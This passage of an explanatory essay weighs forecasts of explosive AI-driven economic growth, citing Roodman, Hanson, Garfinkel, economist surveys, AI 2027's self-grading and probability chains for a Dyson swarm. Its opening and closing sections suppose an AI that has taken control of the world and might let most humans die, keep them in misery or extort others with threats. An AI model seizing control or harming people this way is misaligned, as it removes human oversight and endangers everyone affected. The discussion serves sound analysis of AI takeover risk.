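An AI with mild concern for humans could treat them in very different ways. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Keeping people alive in shelters would take less, and keeping them only as computer simulations would take perhaps a trillionth. An AI that cared very little might choose whichever option needs the least, or keep a few thousand people alive and let the rest die. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial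 Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) puts the deaths of all humans and of almost all humans in the same category, so sparing only a few thousand people would still count as omnicide.

Hostility is the only attitude in the table under which people would be worse off for needing almost no resources to survive, because a hostile AI could keep them alive in misery just as easily. Greenblatt thinks an AI might develop strong preferences about humans because they feature heavily in its training, or might threaten people to extort something from another power that cared about them. He considers both unlikely, and expects most AIs would, on reflection, lose interest in the particular people alive today. But if an AI did carry out such a threat, he thinks the result would probably be worse than death.

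## How far projections of this length can be trusted

No machine expansion has ever happened, so forecasts of one can't be checked against an earlier case. Supporters of fast growth often turn instead to the history of the human economy. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) puts world output at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, when some four million people lived on about $400 a year each, $741 billion in 1820 and almost $74 trillion in 2019, all in 1990 dollars. Output therefore doubled about nine times in the first 11,800 years and nearly seven times in the next 200. If growth has sped up that much before, it might do so again.

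### Extrapolating past growth

Hanson (2000) treats the acceleration of economic growth as a series of jumps. He divides history into hunting, farming and industry, each with a fairly steady doubling time. Farming and industry each grew roughly a hundred times as fast as the era before. World output had most recently doubled in 19 years, so another hundredfold jump in the growth rate would cut the doubling time to about ten weeks. But history contains only two such jumps, which is very little evidence about whether a third will happen or how large it would be.

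Roodman fits a smooth curve with random shocks. Without the shocks, it is roughly

d*Y*/d*t* = *cY*^(1+*B*)

where *Y* is world output and *c* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, and each doubling takes 2^(−*B*) times as long as the previous one. The figures along Roodman's curve imply that *B* is about 0.56, so each doubling is about a third shorter than the last. After the 19-year doubling that ended in 2019, the next would take 13 years and the one after that about 9. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 years, and output would become infinite around 2059. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side.

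Under the model, the chance that growth never explodes is 1 in 10^69. That figure is valid only if the model is right, and there are already signs that it isn't. On the model's smooth curve, world output grows by about 8.5 per cent a year by 2026, more than twice the actual rate. Roodman himself found that, relative to the model, growth was surprisingly fast in the nineteenth century and has been surprisingly slow since 1990.

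An earlier extrapolation of this kind did worse. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and, evidently as a joke, gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date when population would become infinite. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

Roodman's model projects infinite output, which he doesn't expect to happen. He takes it as a sign that the model leaves out something that would become important, such as the time innovations need to spread, or natural resources. When he adds resources that the economy can use up, the model's explosive growth turns into a collapse.

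In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel objects to the data. As far as he can tell, the estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC in a classic paper by the economist Michael Kremer come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost nothing to suggest that this continued an older trend of acceleration. He thinks a single transition fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration does.

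One reader agreed that the ancient figures were too noisy to use, since a 1.5-fold error in the population estimate for AD 1 could change the result. The same reader still preferred continuous acceleration, because growth kept speeding up after 1500, when the data are better, and a model with separate jumps needs more parameters. Another reply to Garfinkel noted that he mostly tests whether *B* equals 1, although any value above zero eventually makes output infinite. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, concludes in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that the data fit acceleration reasonably well but ambiguously.

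For a machine economy, the cause of the acceleration matters more than the shape of the curve. On the usual account, more people had more ideas, better ideas raised output, and higher output fed more people, until richer families began having fewer children. Davidson's 2021 report uses this account to explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the past 150 years. In an economy that could manufacture its own workers, higher output would again lead to more workers. History therefore gives some support to the feedback loop in the growth models, but very little to any particular date or doubling time.

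Open Philanthropy's summary of that report also argues, more modestly, that without a good understanding of what drives growth, 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another increase. That seems right, but it justifies keeping an open mind about explosive growth, not expecting it.

### Steady growth cannot last either

Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that growth of 2 or 3 per cent a year is not a safe long-run assumption, although people who doubt an explosion often treat it as one. At 2 per cent a year, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Karnofsky expects growth to stagnate, explode or collapse instead.

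In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky disputes some readers' reply that people might keep getting more value from the same materials. Even if he is right, a limit thousands of years away is weak evidence about the next fifty years, because growth could fade so slowly that nobody alive would notice. The argument also applies to explosive growth, which would reach the same limit within about 250 years if output doubled every year and within 20 if it doubled every month.

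### Slow adoption

In a well-known 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against a sudden transformation and expect the economic effects of AI to take decades. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies still have to turn them into products, and users have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production lines, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI has to learn many skills through use in the real world, where mistakes can do serious harm. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, have had to expand slowly for this reason.

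Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepts part of this. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually did half of them. He gives a 25 per cent chance of less than three years and a 50 per cent chance of less than ten. Personal computers took about twenty years to spread to most jobs, though AI has spread faster so far. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy is well under way about a year after superintelligence arrives.

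Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, makes a similar objection to that scenario. Antena 3's Romanian news report *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* quotes him as saying that the enormous inertia of the real world will delay complete social change.

A takeover would remove much of the inertia that slows adoption, though tests would still take time. But the build-up in *AI 2027* begins with human money and consent, so slow adoption would still delay it. An AI that took control early would start with few robots in the economy.

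The arguments about adoption also show why calculating a growth rate is different from predicting one. The reader who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder doubted that Binder's work showed an industrial explosion was likely, and also put the risk of human extinction in the next ten years at about one in ten million. That estimate seems far too confident given how little evidence there is, but the reader can hold it without disputing any entry in Binder's tables.

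### What economists and forecasters expect

Most economists expect much slower growth than the scenarios describe. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues, ran from October 2025 to February 2026. According to Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, it covered 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 401 members of the public.

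Swedroe reports in *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* that 61 per cent of the economists surveyed expected moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts' median forecast for annual growth was only 2.5 per cent. Klement reports that moderate progress would add just 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points to growth. Even under rapid progress, only AI industry insiders expected growth above 4 per cent.

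*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) accepts that AI capabilities are already exploding, but considers growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. It suggests 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. In an October *Financial Times* survey of 94 economists, 54 per cent expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significantly from AI over the next decade (冷眸, 2026, *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美*).

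The Forecasting Research Institute found that about 80 per cent of each group it asked expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) compares this with a much more optimistic view from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. But even Clark's figure of $44 trillion for US GDP by 2030, which he connects with "singularity-like conditions", would need growth of only about 8 per cent a year.

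The surveys mostly cover the next five or ten years, in an economy that still employs people. Even if AI that could do any desk job arrived in 2029, factories would have little time to multiply by 2030. The low forecasts are therefore good evidence that economists don't expect a machine economy soon, but weak evidence about how fast one would grow.

Forecasters may also be too cautious about AI itself. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But forecasters who misjudged software could still be right about steelworks, because they have a much longer record of those to learn from.

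### How AI 2027 has done so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that the quantities it measured had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on a well-known coding test was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, while the scenario had predicted 85 per cent.

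The overall grade depends on how one combines the results. A simple average of the predictions' scores is 75 per cent, but nearly half of the predictions concern computing power. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, a grader explained that AI's contribution to research scored very low mostly because the estimate of its starting point had been lowered. The grade therefore partly measures how the forecasters' view of early 2025 has changed.

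Critics have concentrated on the model behind the scenario's dates. It extrapolates AI's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal criticised a version in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The horizon then becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at a minute or an hour, so the curve's shape largely determines the forecast date.

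The forecasters have conceded much of this, and they admit that a graph they published with the forecast contained an error. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method has "huge weaknesses". How long a horizon an AI would need to replace programmers is unclear, and people disagree strongly about whether the doublings get shorter. The team now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

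They also defend the scenario as a way of thinking. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working out specific ones is useful even when each is unlikely. According to a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI when they published the scenario, and their median dates were somewhat later. This is a fair reply to readers who took the story as a firm prediction, but it also means that the story's dates are not their central estimate.

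Those estimates have changed a lot in a short time. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change partly to a cut in the time horizon he thought such an AI would need, from three years to one.

A larger change followed in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now all expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had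 put the chance of AI contributing this much by November below 4 per cent.

METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the published report omits some of the findings behind its conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half.

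Other data from inside AI companies suggest slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than the benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* implied. Both sets of data could be right, since AI might speed up research a great deal by doing many short tasks. But the speed-up may not continue if longer tasks stay difficult.

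Critics' forecasts can also be wrong. *My AI Predictions for 2027* said that AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself by the end of that year. If METR's estimate is even roughly correct, that prediction already looks doubtful.

None of this tests the industrial part of *AI 2027*, whose special economic zones appear only in mid-2028. If events from April 2025 onward moved at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the million robots a month it projects for the end of 2028 would arrive in early 2031. But there is no particular reason to expect factories to be delayed by the same proportion as software, and even a perfect record on software would be weak evidence about doubling times for machines.

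### Predicting technologies before anyone can build them

Forecasts of expansion depend on specific machines as well as on growth rates. To fill the gap it sees in research on how hard such machines would be to develop, Epoch AI proposes a procedure with three steps:

1. Define the technology precisely, for example as a self-replicating probe that travels at a large fraction of light speed.
2. State what the AI can do, how many copies exist, how fast they run and what equipment they control.
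3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Asking what a billion AIs at the level of the best human experts could do is useful even without knowing what a superintelligence would think of. If they could develop a technology in five years, a billion smarter AIs could too. If they would probably fail, the debate can move on to which extra ability would make the difference.

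Exploratory engineering of this kind has had some successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived the rocket equation and argued that liquid fuels could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. His reasoning was robust to the details of the design because a rocket's starting mass depends so strongly on its exhaust speed. To gain the 9.5 kilometres a second needed for low orbit, a rocket burning hydrogen and oxygen has to start at about eight times its final mass. A gunpowder rocket, with an exhaust speed of roughly one kilometre a second, would have to start at more than 13,000 times its final mass.

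Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio and telephone signals through three satellites that stayed above fixed points on the equator, about 19 years before anyone could do it. He was right about the orbits but wrongly expected crews to live on board and maintain the equipment.

Epoch AI warns that it picked these examples to support its case, and that a full list of failed attempts might look much worse. The physicist Gerard O'Neill made one such failed projection in 1974, when he proposed orbital settlements built mostly from lunar material and gave 1988 as the earliest date for one housing 10,000 people. His plan needed cheap, frequent launches, which NASA expected the space shuttle to provide. Early plans called for about one shuttle flight a week, but the shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year.

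Molecular nanotechnology is harder to judge. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer K. Eric Drexler worked out in detail how tiny factories could assemble products from individual molecules. The chemist Richard Smalley later argued that this was chemically impossible. Nobody has built such a factory or seriously tried to build a complete one, and most public money for nanotechnology has gone to materials and electronics. The lack of progress may therefore come from the difficulty of the task or from a lack of effort.

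An AI with millions of tireless engineers could remove the second obstacle but would still face the first. Judging by its record, exploratory engineering is also more reliable on whether something is physically possible than on when it will exist. Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule for dismantling Mercury depends on both kinds of claim being right. Nobody has systematically counted the successes and failures, so this pattern rests on a handful of famous cases.

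### How a long chain weakens a forecast

Yudkowsky and Soares warn that plausible steps can make an unlikely path. Suppose an AI already controls the world, and someone predicts that it will be building a large Dyson swarm within 30 years. The table illustrates the warning with invented probabilities for this forecast. The last two columns give the chance that the whole forecast comes true if one assumption takes its low or high value and the others keep their middle values.

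| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Forecast if only this is low | Forecast if only this is high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines learn to run an economy without people | 40% | 70% | 90% | 6% | 13% |
| That economy doubles every two years or faster | 20% | 50% | 80% | 4% | 16% |
| The AI wants to expand quickly | 40% | 70% | 90% | 6% | 13% |
| Machines in space copy themselves fast enough | 10% | 50% | 80% | 2% | 16% |
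| No war or breakdown stops the build-up | 60% | 80% | 95% | 7% | 12% |

With the middle values, the forecast has a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 10 per cent. Using all the low values gives 0.2 per cent, and using all the high values gives 49 per cent. Two people who disagree moderately about each step could therefore reach overall probabilities that differ by a factor of about 250.

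Copying speed in space and the doubling time on Earth affect the result most because their ranges are the widest. The ranges are invented, but their ordering by width is reasonable, since nobody has run a self-copying factory anywhere and one in space would face extra problems.

Multiplying separate estimates can also make a forecast look too unlikely, because the steps often succeed or fail together. An AI able to run an economy without people would probably also be better at speeding it up and at designing machines for space. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be a brilliant engineer or a mediocre one. The brilliant one has chances of 90, 80 and 80 per cent on the three engineering steps, and the mediocre one has chances of 50, 20 and 20 per cent. Each step still has the same average chance as in the table, but the probability of the whole forecast rises from 10 to 17 per cent.

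A single bad estimate can make an otherwise careful projection badly wrong. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted a retrospective on Cotra's earlier forecast of advanced AI. She and Davidson made close estimates of spending and the price of computing power, but they assumed that algorithms improved by 30 per cent a year when the real figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, that error alone compounds to a factor of about 65. Cotra had said that she was least sure of her estimate of algorithmic progress.

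A long chain of assumptions weakens forecasts of precise dates far more than forecasts of general direction. If the economy doubled only every five years, solar panels would still cover all the Earth's land in about 42 years. The forecast that an AI in control would eventually cover much of the Earth with industry assumes only that machines can do without people, that the AI wants to expand and that there is no lasting interruption. The table's middle values give this forecast a probability of 39 per cent, four times that of a Dyson swarm within 30 years.
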